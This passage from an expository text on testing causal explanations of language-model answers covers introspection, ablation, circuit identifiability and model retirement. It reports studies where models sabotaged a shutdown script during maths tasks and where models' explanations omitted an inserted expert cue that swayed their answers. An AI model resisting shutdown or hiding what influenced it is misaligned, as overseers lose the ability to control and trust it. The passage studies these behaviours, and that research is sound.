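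Training models on examples made them much better at saying whether an insertion had changed their answer, but they still struggled to mention the insertion when they explained their answers. Reinforcement learning worked better. The model got a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no effect, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on one of the datasets not used in training. Always mentioning the insertion would give a correlation of zero, so the models had learned to be selective about which insertions they mentioned.

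The improvement carried over only weakly from one kind of insertion to the other. A model trained to disclose inserted words may therefore still fail to disclose the influence of a user's opinion, and a good score on one kind of influence is weak evidence about the others. *Position* (2026) proposes training for consistency more broadly, by changing the factors described as decisive in a chain of thought and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the chain implies. This could test factors that nobody had planted, but it would miss causes absent from the chain.

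### Can a model detect its own internal states?

The experiments described so far change the text or train the model. Researchers can also change an activation directly and test whether the model detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, researchers told each model that they might inject a "thought" into it. On some trials, they then added an activation pattern for a concept, such as text in all capitals. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named the concept correctly.

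It did so before the pattern had affected its text in a way that could have revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own words. Some information about its internal state must have reached the report directly. But the study warns that everything in the model's reply beyond detecting and naming the concept may be invented. For example, the model could correctly report that something about capitals was present but wrongly describe what that was like or how the model noticed it.

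Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and asked about them afterwards. This is closer to the visitor's situation, because the event is already over when the question is asked. By default, the model denied that anything had happened, reporting only 0.3% of injections. When given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false reports increased by only 0.6 percentage points. Inside the network, the researchers found clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. As in Cheah and colleagues' experiments, the model's later computation contained information that its answers left out.

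The model was worse at identifying the concept. The researchers used nine concepts, so perfect identification would supply about 3.17 bits of information if all were equally common. The model's answers supplied 1.05 bits with the document and 0.61 without it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that this kind of detection doesn't depend on the content. A model may detect that something unusual happened without being able to identify it.

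These results show that a model's report can sometimes reflect its internal state, but an injected concept is inserted from outside, and the model has been told to look for it. The summer sentence in the library's notice is an ordinary part of the context, which the network processes alongside everything else. To explain "5 p.m." correctly, the model would have to report which of many normal influences made the difference, which it doesn't have to do to detect an injected concept.

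## How can a causal account of one response be tested?

An investigator usually builds an account to fit the response she wants to explain, so the fit can't count as evidence for it. In the library case, one account of "5 p.m." was that the model checked the date against the summer timetable, and another was that it copied the 5 from "5 June". Both fit the response. She can test them by changing the date to Friday 4 September, when summer hours are over. The timetable account predicts "6 p.m." and the copying account predicts "4 p.m."

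A test of this kind has four steps:

1. Derive a prediction about an intervention that nobody used to build the account. If there is a rival account, pick an intervention on which the two disagree.
2. Before running anything, decide what to measure, how many runs to make and how large a change would count.
3. Make the change and measure the result.
4. Make a control change, which lacks the claimed cause but is otherwise as similar as possible, and compare the two results.

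A good control would be to change the date to Friday 12 June, which is still in the summer period, so the timetable account predicts "5 p.m." again. If the answer changed for 12 June too, the September result might show only that the model is sensitive to dates.

The second step protects against luck. If each of 20 irrelevant changes has a 5% chance of seeming to work, an investigator who tries them all has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success.

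### Why did some models resist shutdown?

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script that would have interrupted them partway through a series of maths problems. One possible account was that the models had a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in a similar set-up and concluded instead that the model was told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not determine which took priority.

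The two accounts disagree about what clearer instructions would do. If the model was only confused about priorities, stating them should end the resistance. If it wanted to survive, some resistance should remain, especially when the model learns that a newer model will replace it. The team ran Gemini 1,000 times under each condition and counted anything other than immediate compliance as resistance:

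| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The last row is a control. It keeps the shutdown but removes the conflict with the task, and the resistance disappears.

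The researchers had adjusted the wording of their instructions after seeing how Gemini failed, so Gemini's perfect score was partly a result of that adjustment. To check this, they gave the same wording to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and neither resisted in 500 runs.

We can infer a lot about individual runs from these rates, unlike the rates for the visitor's remark in the library example. Resistance fell from 16% of runs to none in 1,000 under the clearer instruction, so a true rate above about 0.3% is unlikely. If the true rate is no higher than that, at least about 98% of the runs that resisted would have complied under the clearer instruction, regardless of how the random draws turn out. The unclear priority therefore passes the but-for test for almost all of them.

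A weak preference for survival could also pass this test if it determined the response only when the instructions left the choice open. The team accepts that a mild preference is possible and concludes only that this set-up is poorly suited to detecting one.

The result also depends on the wording. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it, and they were also less effective than DeepMind's when tested in DeepMind's set-up. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's paper on more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, reports that behaviour varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

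### When changing an activation misleads

DeepMind's team changed only the text. Changing activations allows more precise tests, but the results are easier to misread.

Ablation can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Suppose a feature's activation is between 3 and 5 on every ordinary prompt. If an investigator sets it to 0 and the answer changes, the feature may have caused the answer, or the unusual value may have disrupted later layers. She can reduce the risk of disruption by using the feature's value from a similar prompt instead of 0, as in activation patching. She should also make an equally large change to an unrelated feature as a control.

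Other components may also compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair or the "hydra effect". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example of the redundancy that makes this possible. Two internal units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. When the input is 1, switching off A alone doesn't change the output, as with the museum's two documents. But when the input is 0, switching A on changes the output to 1.

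One remedy is to activate a component where it is normally inactive, as well as removing it where it is active. This shows that the component can produce the output, but not that it did so in the original run. Showing that requires Halpern's test, which removes A while holding B at its original value. Knowing which components to hold fixed is much harder in a large network, and *The Dead Salmons* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem.

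Patching only part of an activation can cause the opposite error, in which a component seems to matter when it doesn't. The paper cites Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, who found that patching a subspace (one or a few directions within an activation) can change the output through an alternative pathway. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for June and −1 for March, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both months, but if it rose to 1, later layers would produce "5 p.m."

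The activation in the March run is therefore (−1, 0), and in the June run it is (1, 0). An investigator who suspects the diagonal direction, in which both numbers rise together, copies only that part of the June activation into the March run. This adds 1 to each number:

$$(-1,\,0) + (1,\,1) = (0,\,1)$$

The answer changes to "5 p.m." because the patch has activated a dormant route that neither prompt uses, though the result makes the diagonal direction seem to carry the month to the output. The investigator can detect this by copying the whole June activation, (1, 0), which leaves the second number at 0 and the answer unchanged. When copying part of an activation has an effect that copying all of it doesn't, a dormant route is a likely reason. She can also check whether values like (0, 1) ever occur on ordinary prompts.

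### Explaining a random network

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance.

*The Dead Salmons* is named after this experiment and cites similar results for several kinds of AI explanation, including attribution scores, features and circuits. These methods can produce plausible accounts of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

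The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to the real network and to copies with random weights. If $B$ is the number of random copies, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

A small $p$ means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test needn't take much compute.

The paper tries this with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing at predicting whether each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews was positive. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

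Random networks do well because the words are in the input, and random layers preserve some of the information in those words. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that the network computed the information the probe finds. The results don't show that BERT's layers lack information about sentiment or grammar.

The same check works for an account of one response. An investigator can use her method to explain a random copy's output on the same prompt, then test whether that account predicts the effects of interventions on the copy as well as the original account does for the real network. If it does, she has no reason to think her method detected anything the network learned. Passing is a low bar, according to the paper, because an account can beat a random baseline and still describe the wrong mechanism.

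### What attribution scores leave out

Even with a correctly calculated attribution score, an investigator may not be able to predict what a particular change would do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved this for methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. Linear means roughly that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its scores are the sums of theirs. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a popular method, meet both conditions.

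The theorem also assumes that the model belongs to a moderately rich class, whose members can behave in many different ways near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, the scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. For example, the score for income might be no better than a coin toss for telling whether a higher income would lower an applicant's predicted risk of default.

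The museum's leaflet and web page show how this can happen. In each row below, "5 p.m." has probability 0.9 with both documents and 0.1 with neither:

| How the documents affect the answer | Leaflet's Shapley value | Probability of "5 p.m." without the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Each adds the same amount to the log-odds | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| The model needs both | 2.2 | 0.1 |

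The score is the same in all three cases, although deleting the leaflet changes nothing in one and nearly eliminates the answer in another. A Shapley value averages over several contexts, so models with the same average can behave differently in the context that matters. The theorem is about what scores can guarantee, so it doesn't imply that they are misleading for every model.

A direct query avoids the problem because it measures the output after the change instead of inferring it from a summary. Deleting the leaflet and running the model again distinguishes all three rows. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that brute-force querying can outperform Shapley-based scores and Integrated Gradients. But the investigator has to decide which change she cares about and learns only about the changes she tries.

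*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution can fail even for extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together. In the museum example, the two documents would count as one source. Their joint score would be 4.4 in every row, which is exactly how much the log-odds would fall if someone deleted both.

### Does an explanation use the cause of the answer?

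A model's explanation of its own answer is harder to test, because the model might use a cause without mentioning it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether the computation that writes an explanation uses the cause that produced the answer. The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (B)." The expert always named a wrong option. The prompt then gave that option as the model's answer and asked the model why it had chosen that option.

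| Model | Rise in the rate of choosing the expert's option | Explanations that credited the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

The expert's opinion clearly caused many of the wrong answers, but in three of the four models at most 1.8% of explanations credited it. Some explanations were right to leave it out, because the models didn't always follow the expert. But even when the first three models had followed the advice, their explanations credited the expert in only 1.84%, 0.53% and 3.12% of cases. Explanations were limited to 48 tokens, though a manual check found that the limit had cut off few mentions of the expert.

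Eftekharizadeh looked for hidden use of the expert's opinion by comparing prompts in which the expert named different wrong options but the answer to be explained stayed the same. Changing the expert's choice alters the probabilities of the explanation's first token. The effect of an intervention on the network can be expressed as a percentage of that change, where 100% means it had the same effect as rewriting the expert's sentence.

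In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This had an effect of 19.4%, but activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option had almost the same effect, 18.9%. The copying had put activations from the expert's sentence onto the wrong words, and this disruption changed the output whichever option the expert had named. When a neutral sentence of the same length kept the positions aligned, the choice of option made no detectable difference.

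Another test looked for a few components that accounted for most of the effect. In earlier work with a different kind of cue, similar methods found 24 of 476 components that recovered 91% of the effect on the answer. For the explanation, the leading components didn't beat randomly chosen ones of the same kind by the margin set in advance.

### A direction fitted to shuffled labels

The main test was for a direction in the activations that represented the expert's choice. For each question, Eftekharizadeh recorded the activation at the point where the model answers, first with the expert naming one option and then another. Combining the differences between these activations over many questions gave a direction for each change of option. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions predicted the differences on new questions with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

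The next step was to erase the direction. If $h$ is the activation and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \langle h, v\rangle\, v$$

removes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. Erasing it changed the start of the explanation by 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice. This is tiny, but it was reliably above zero and clearly larger than the effect of erasing a random direction drawn to match the typical spread of the activations. Many investigators would have stopped there and concluded that the explanation used the expert's opinion.

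Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control by scrambling, for each question, the labels that recorded which options the expert had named, then fitting a new direction to the same activations in the same way. The new direction contained no systematic information about the expert's choice, but erasing it reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. The result failed the test set in advance, which required this share to be reliably below 50%. Erasing each direction removed a similar amount from the activation, so a larger edit doesn't explain the control's effect.

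Most of the apparent effect therefore didn't depend on which option the expert had named. A smaller part may have depended on it, since the original direction had a reliably larger effect than the shuffled one in two of three repetitions. Shuffling the labels also changes which pairs of options appear together in the data, so the control is imperfect. Still, comparing the original direction only with a random one would have led to a much stronger conclusion than the evidence supports.

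The two Qwen models failed for other reasons. In Qwen3-1.7B there was no detectable effect to explain. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the activation's value along the direction with its value from the other prompt had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% and failed the specificity rule.

The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed in all three repetitions. Replacing the value along the direction had an effect of about 0.047%, and the shuffled direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of that effect. The repetitions aren't independent confirmations, because they shared the same estimate for the real direction and differed only in their controls.

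The pass has two other weaknesses. First, the real direction changed the activation roughly three times as much as the shuffled one and twelve times as much as the random one. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, an equally large shuffled edit would reproduce roughly half of the effect, and the result might then not pass. Second, changing the expert's choice also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining. The explanation may have changed because of this disagreement rather than because of the particular option the expert chose. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with both alternative explanations and leaves the rule unchanged.

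Results from the same model show why it helps to set aside fresh data for the final test. On an earlier set of questions, erasing the direction had a small effect with the expected sign, and the interval excluded zero. On the final set, the estimated effect had the opposite sign, and the interval included zero.

### Why a failed test means "not established"

These failures don't show that the explanations ignored the expert. The main test edited only one direction at one position in an early layer, where the expert's choice was easiest to read. The expert's sentence was still in the context, so the model could get information directly from it through attention. The network might also represent the expert's choice in a way that no single direction captures. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failed test as "not established" for the pathway tested, and a pass as necessary but not sufficient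 for a causal claim.

Failing a test counts more against an account if the test was likely to detect a real effect. Suppose an account has an even chance of being true, and 30% of true accounts and 5% of false ones pass the test. Passing raises the account's probability to 86%, but failing lowers it only to 42%. If 95% of true accounts would pass, and still 5% of false ones, failing lowers the probability to 5%.

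Tests of internal mechanisms are often more like the 30% case, because the investigator may be looking in the wrong place. Changing the prompt can be a more decisive test when the account predicts a definite result. For example, someone might claim that the library's chatbot would have answered "6 p.m." without the sentence about summer hours. If the chatbot still answers "5 p.m." in 100 reruns without that sentence, the claim is almost certainly false. The sentence could still have caused the original answer through preemption, but that claim needs a different test.

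## Can incompatible accounts of the same response all pass the tests?

Competing accounts of the same response may pass the same tests. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that passes the accepted tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrowed the term from statistics in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* and asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable.

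In their sense, two accounts are incompatible if they explain the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. "The chatbot used the summer sentence" and "an attention head carried 'an hour earlier' to the end of the question" are compatible, because the second could describe how the first happened.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

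To be able to check every candidate explanation, Méloux and colleagues trained a small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Its task was XOR, which means answering 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

There are several ways to work this out. One is to check that at least one switch is up and that they aren't both up. Another is to check whether the first is up and the second down, or the reverse. These methods always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps. The researchers wanted to know which steps the network had learned and which neurons carried them out.

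They first looked for circuits by running each possible one with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. Then they tried to interpret every neuron in these circuits as a logical step. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both switches are down, 1 when one is up and 2 when both are up. An investigator who counts anything above 0.5 as "on" will conclude that the neuron detects whether at least one switch is up, but one who uses a cut-off of 1.5 will conclude that it detects whether both are up. An interpretation passes if all its steps fit together from the inputs to the output. The circuits had 45,543 passing interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

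The researchers also started with an algorithm and searched the network for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms for this network but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. So even a test that intervened inside the network couldn't determine which algorithm the network used.

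As the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of one circuit. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, as one would expect if the tasks left it less spare capacity. That might help with language models, which learn many tasks. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

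Matching the output is an even weaker test when an account covers only one response. A circuit for XOR has to be right for all four combinations of inputs, but a circuit that always produces "5" would reproduce the library chatbot's "5 p.m." An investigator can rule out that circuit only by changing something.

### Different circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for more than one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this with GPT-2 and the indirect object identification task described earlier, in which the model has to name Mary, not John, as the person who gets the drink. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each preferred the right name every time, even with all of GPT-2's other connections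 set to zero. They had only 96 connections in common. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of connections, their overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{96}{2351} \approx 4.1\%$$

Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections.

Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are at work when GPT-2 runs normally. Their result is good evidence that each circuit can do the task, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses both. Similarly, the museum's chatbot could have recalled the closing time from its training, but that doesn't mean it did so when it had the leaflet.

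Chen's team looked for differences, whereas Mahale's 2026 preprint, *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined how much circuits differ when analysts merely make different reasonable choices. Mahale studied the same task in GPT-2 small and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. The study combined options for seven choices, such as how to ablate a connection and how to score the result, all taken from published software. Of the 15,840 resulting settings, 7,561 produced a usable claim. In the rest, no circuit met the required threshold.

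A fixed program turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers dominated and how widely the circuit was spread, in a form meant for the technical documents that EU law requires. There were nine different statements. If $n_c$ settings led to statement $c$ and there were $N$ settings in all, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This came to 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the settings, was that the behaviour came from a widely spread circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it came from a sparse circuit in the late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

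The 73.2% figure overstates the conflict because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same statement, which, judging by the counts, was the one about early layers. If so, these circuits account for about 87% of the settings behind that statement, and the late-layer statement describes only small circuits. A list of the ten most important connections and a list of the top 10,000 can point to different layers without either being wrong. When Mahale ignored size in the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The 27.1% figure is a fairer measure of how often analysts would contradict each other, and it is still high for evidence that someone might rely on.

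The preprint has one author and covers one small model and one task. A repeat on a second model, Pythia-160m, is planned but has not been run. The threshold also rejected only 0.3% of the settings that used one scoring method but 78% of those that used another.

These circuits are meant to explain how GPT-2 handles a task, not why it gave one response. Some of the disagreement may arise because the model handles different prompts differently, as the work on per-prompt circuits suggests. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that one circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well while combining distinct mechanisms, and that circuits found on one variant of a task may work poorly on another.

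### One mechanism or several?

Circuits that share few connections might still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that search methods pick from many interchangeable circuits, so structural differences are poor evidence of different mechanisms.

They used a copying task in which the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with D. They grouped words by how often they appeared in the training data, searched for circuits separately for each group, and repeated each search three times. This gave 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The average overlap between circuits for different groups ranged from 37% in the largest model to 76% in the smallest.

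The team then tested whether these differences affected what the circuits did. They took the connections that every group shared and added those found for only one group of words, such as rare words. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other groups was 81% to 97% of the gain on the group the added connections came from. They also replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt using words from a different group. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts used the same group.

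To check that such tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small models to answer by two methods, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that the two methods relied on different components. In these models, connections specific to one method gave no benefit on the other, so the comparison can distinguish two mechanisms when they exist.

Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits were not interchangeable because they succeeded on different examples:

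| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What changed between searches | The words in the prompts | The analyst's settings |
| How often two circuits were both right or both wrong | 78–93% (four larger models) | 60% |
| Agreement corrected for chance | – | Close to zero |
| Whether connections help on other prompts | Yes, nearly as much | Not tested |
| Swapping activations between prompts | Little or no difference between groups | Not tested |

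The correction for chance is Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two circuits that are each right on 72% of examples would agree on about 60% of them by chance, since $0.72^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 0.60$. Mahale found a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right.

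However, the 78% to 93% agreement also has to be corrected for chance. The circuits in those four models were right on about 88% to 96% of examples on average, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% by chance. The two studies may therefore not disagree on this measure, and the case for one mechanism depends on the other tests.

A low kappa is also weak evidence for several mechanisms. It shows that the circuits make unrelated mistakes, but two incomplete copies of the same mechanism might do that too. In Mahale's study, circuits of the least accurate sizes were right only about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve, so they hardly explain how GPT-2 does the task.

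The activation swaps worked best in the later layers, when the model may already have found the answer. So they show that the model represents the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but not necessarily that it finds the answer in the same way.

Both conclusions could hold, since one study changed the words and kept the method fixed, while the other changed the method. To decide between them for GPT-2, an investigator could take pairs of Mahale's circuits that are equally large and accurate but lead to opposite statements, and remove the connections unique to each circuit from the full model, first separately and then together. If the behaviour survived each separate removal but not the joint one, that would suggest two routes, each enough on its own. If it survived the joint removal but disappeared when the investigator removed the connections the circuits share, the circuits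 would look more like variants of one mechanism. The investigator should repeat this on a model with two known routes, and remove equally many random connections as a control.

If the circuits are variants of one mechanism, choosing which one to use in explaining a response is mostly arbitrary. If they are separate routes and both were active, an account that names only one leaves out part of the cause.

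### Testing every subset of 12 neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied individual answers, which is closer to our question. Yavuz started from a demonstration by the AI company Goodfire, in which a model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Yavuz asked whether removing a smaller or different group of neurons could have had the same effect.

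The experiments tested three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons that strongly affected the answer and replaced their activations with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, for 28 of 32 question-and-model pairs. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

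A group of 12 neurons has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Two groups with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer in 17 of the 28 cases: 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma.

Separate groups that could change the answer were more common when the model's confidence was lower. Yavuz measured confidence as the score of the correct answer minus the score of the intermediate one. When this difference was below 4, 13 of 15 cases had such groups, compared with 4 of 13 when it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact result may not hold elsewhere.

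Simple arithmetic predicts this pattern. Suppose each neuron reduces Scar's lead by 1. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons can reverse it, and 12 neurons contain four separate groups of three. If the lead is 7.5, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight from the 12 must share at least four. A separate group might still exist among the thousands of neurons outside the 12, but this test couldn't find it.

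Two accounts can be compatible despite these results. An answer can depend on many neurons at once, so two groups of neurons can both pass the but-for test. The accounts conflict if each claims that its group is the whole mechanism. Yavuz therefore recommends reporting how large a lead the answer had and how many neurons were enough to change it.

Different ablation methods can also produce apparently conflicting accounts of the same neurons. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect.

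The activations were nearly the same for every question. They had a typical size of 2.53 and differed from their average on other questions by only about 0.12. Setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the model depended on, whereas copying them from another question put back nearly the same signal. Both results are correct, but they involve different foils. The neurons help to explain why the model preferred the right answer so strongly rather than less strongly, but not why it answered "Paris" rather than "Stockholm". A control with random neurons can't reveal this, so Yavuz recommends also copying activations from other questions.

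### What to do when several accounts pass

An investigator could report only what all the passing accounts share. Suppose that in one account the museum's chatbot got the closing time from the leaflet, and in another it got it from the web page. In both, the answer came from a document rather than from training, and knowing that may be enough for the museum.

This works less well for circuits. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the task with Mary and John. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. With only these 11 connections, the model ranked the right name higher more than 90% of the time, and with only three of them it did so 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of these three from the full model left its accuracy above 99%, so none was essential by itself, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When the team split the task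 according to the order of the names, they also found accurate circuits that used none of the three.

Keeping only the connections found in every search can also discard too much. In the copying task, the connections found for every group of words recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy. Those found in at least three of the five sets of prompts recovered nearly all of that accuracy in the four larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections found in most runs.

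Stricter tests can also reduce the number of candidates. Chen's team used another search method and required circuits to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token, not just favor the right name. The lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6% to 34%. Making all analysts use the same scoring method reduced the disagreement in Mahale's study from 73.2% to 59.4%. More than one candidate remained in both studies.

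Simplicity is another way to choose between accounts, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that an extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest requiring an account to cover everything in the network or give a causal reason for what it leaves out. For a single response, it is often easier to find an intervention for which the remaining accounts predict different results, as with the September date in the library example. There may sometimes be no such intervention, just as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

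Others accept that there can be several correct explanations at different levels of description. This resolves many apparent conflicts, such as the one between the summer sentence and the attention head. It doesn't resolve the cases found by Méloux and colleagues, who compared explanations at the same level. There is also no obviously best level. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, that circuits made of large components were consistent for a given task but overlapped heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but inconsistent. It also found preliminary evidence that circuits made of features don't solve the problem.

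Finally, one can judge accounts by whether they serve their purpose. Méloux and colleagues cite the dispute over patches that activate dormant routes. Defenders of the method replied in part that its explanations still let people predict and control the model, whether or not they describe its usual mechanism. This standard is reasonable if the investigator specifies which predictions she needs. The museum can use either of two accounts that differ only over which layer copied the closing time from the leaflet. But before its hours change, it has to find out whether the model copied the time or recalled it from training.

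## When can an account of a response no longer be checked?

The museum has to run its chatbot again to find out whether the model copied the closing time from the leaflet or recalled it. A year later, this may be impossible. The claim that the model copied the time would still be true or false, but nobody could test it.

An account of a response can no longer be checked once the model or the records are gone, because nobody can rerun the case. If only the provider, the company that runs the model, can rerun it, everyone else has to trust the provider's report. Even when anyone can rerun the case, the account can't be checked if no result could contradict it.

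An account that makes no predictions can't be checked, even with better records. Suppose someone says that the chatbot answered "5 p.m." because this seemed the most helpful reply. They could have given the same explanation if it had answered "6 p.m." or refused to answer.

An account can also lose its predictions gradually. Suppose an investigator claims that the leaflet caused the answer. She deletes the leaflet, gets the same answer and says that a backup took over. She may be right, since this is how preemption works. But if she responds to every failed test this way without saying what the backup is, no result can count against her account. If she instead says that the backup is the model's memory of this museum, she can test that by replacing the museum's name with an invented one, so that the model has nothing to recall. Deleting the leaflet should then remove the answer.

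### What a rerun needs

Without the weights, an investigator cannot experiment on the model, but she can still compare the account with the records. For example, a claim that the model copied a web page is false if a complete log shows that the page was never in the context. She can also experiment on a similar model, but this only shows what such models tend to do.

In the Hugging Face investigation described earlier, METR couldn't rerun most of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind them. Outside researchers can also lose access to a model with little warning. In 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, its programming model (Kapoor and Narayanan, *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, 2023). After researchers objected, OpenAI kept Codex available to them.

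A company can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Users can't run a retired model, but Anthropic still could, perhaps on behalf of a court.

A test can give the wrong result when part of the context is missing. Suppose the museum's chatbot had both the leaflet and the web page, but the log contains only the leaflet. An investigator who reruns the logged context without the leaflet will see the chatbot's answer disappear and conclude that the leaflet was necessary. In the original conversation it wasn't, because the web page would have been enough. Hidden system prompts and unrecorded tool results can cause the same error. The investigator can still test whether the surviving context is enough to produce the response,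 but even if it is, the missing part may have played a role in the original conversation.

If the operator kept the sampling settings but not the random numbers, the investigator can't find out what the same draw would have produced after a change. She can still compare fresh runs to put bounds on how often the original response could have stayed the same despite the change, as in the example of the visitor's remark. If she doesn't know the temperature either, she can try several and see whether her conclusion holds for all of them. Even with complete settings, she may not be able to reproduce the text exactly, because of the rounding differences described earlier.

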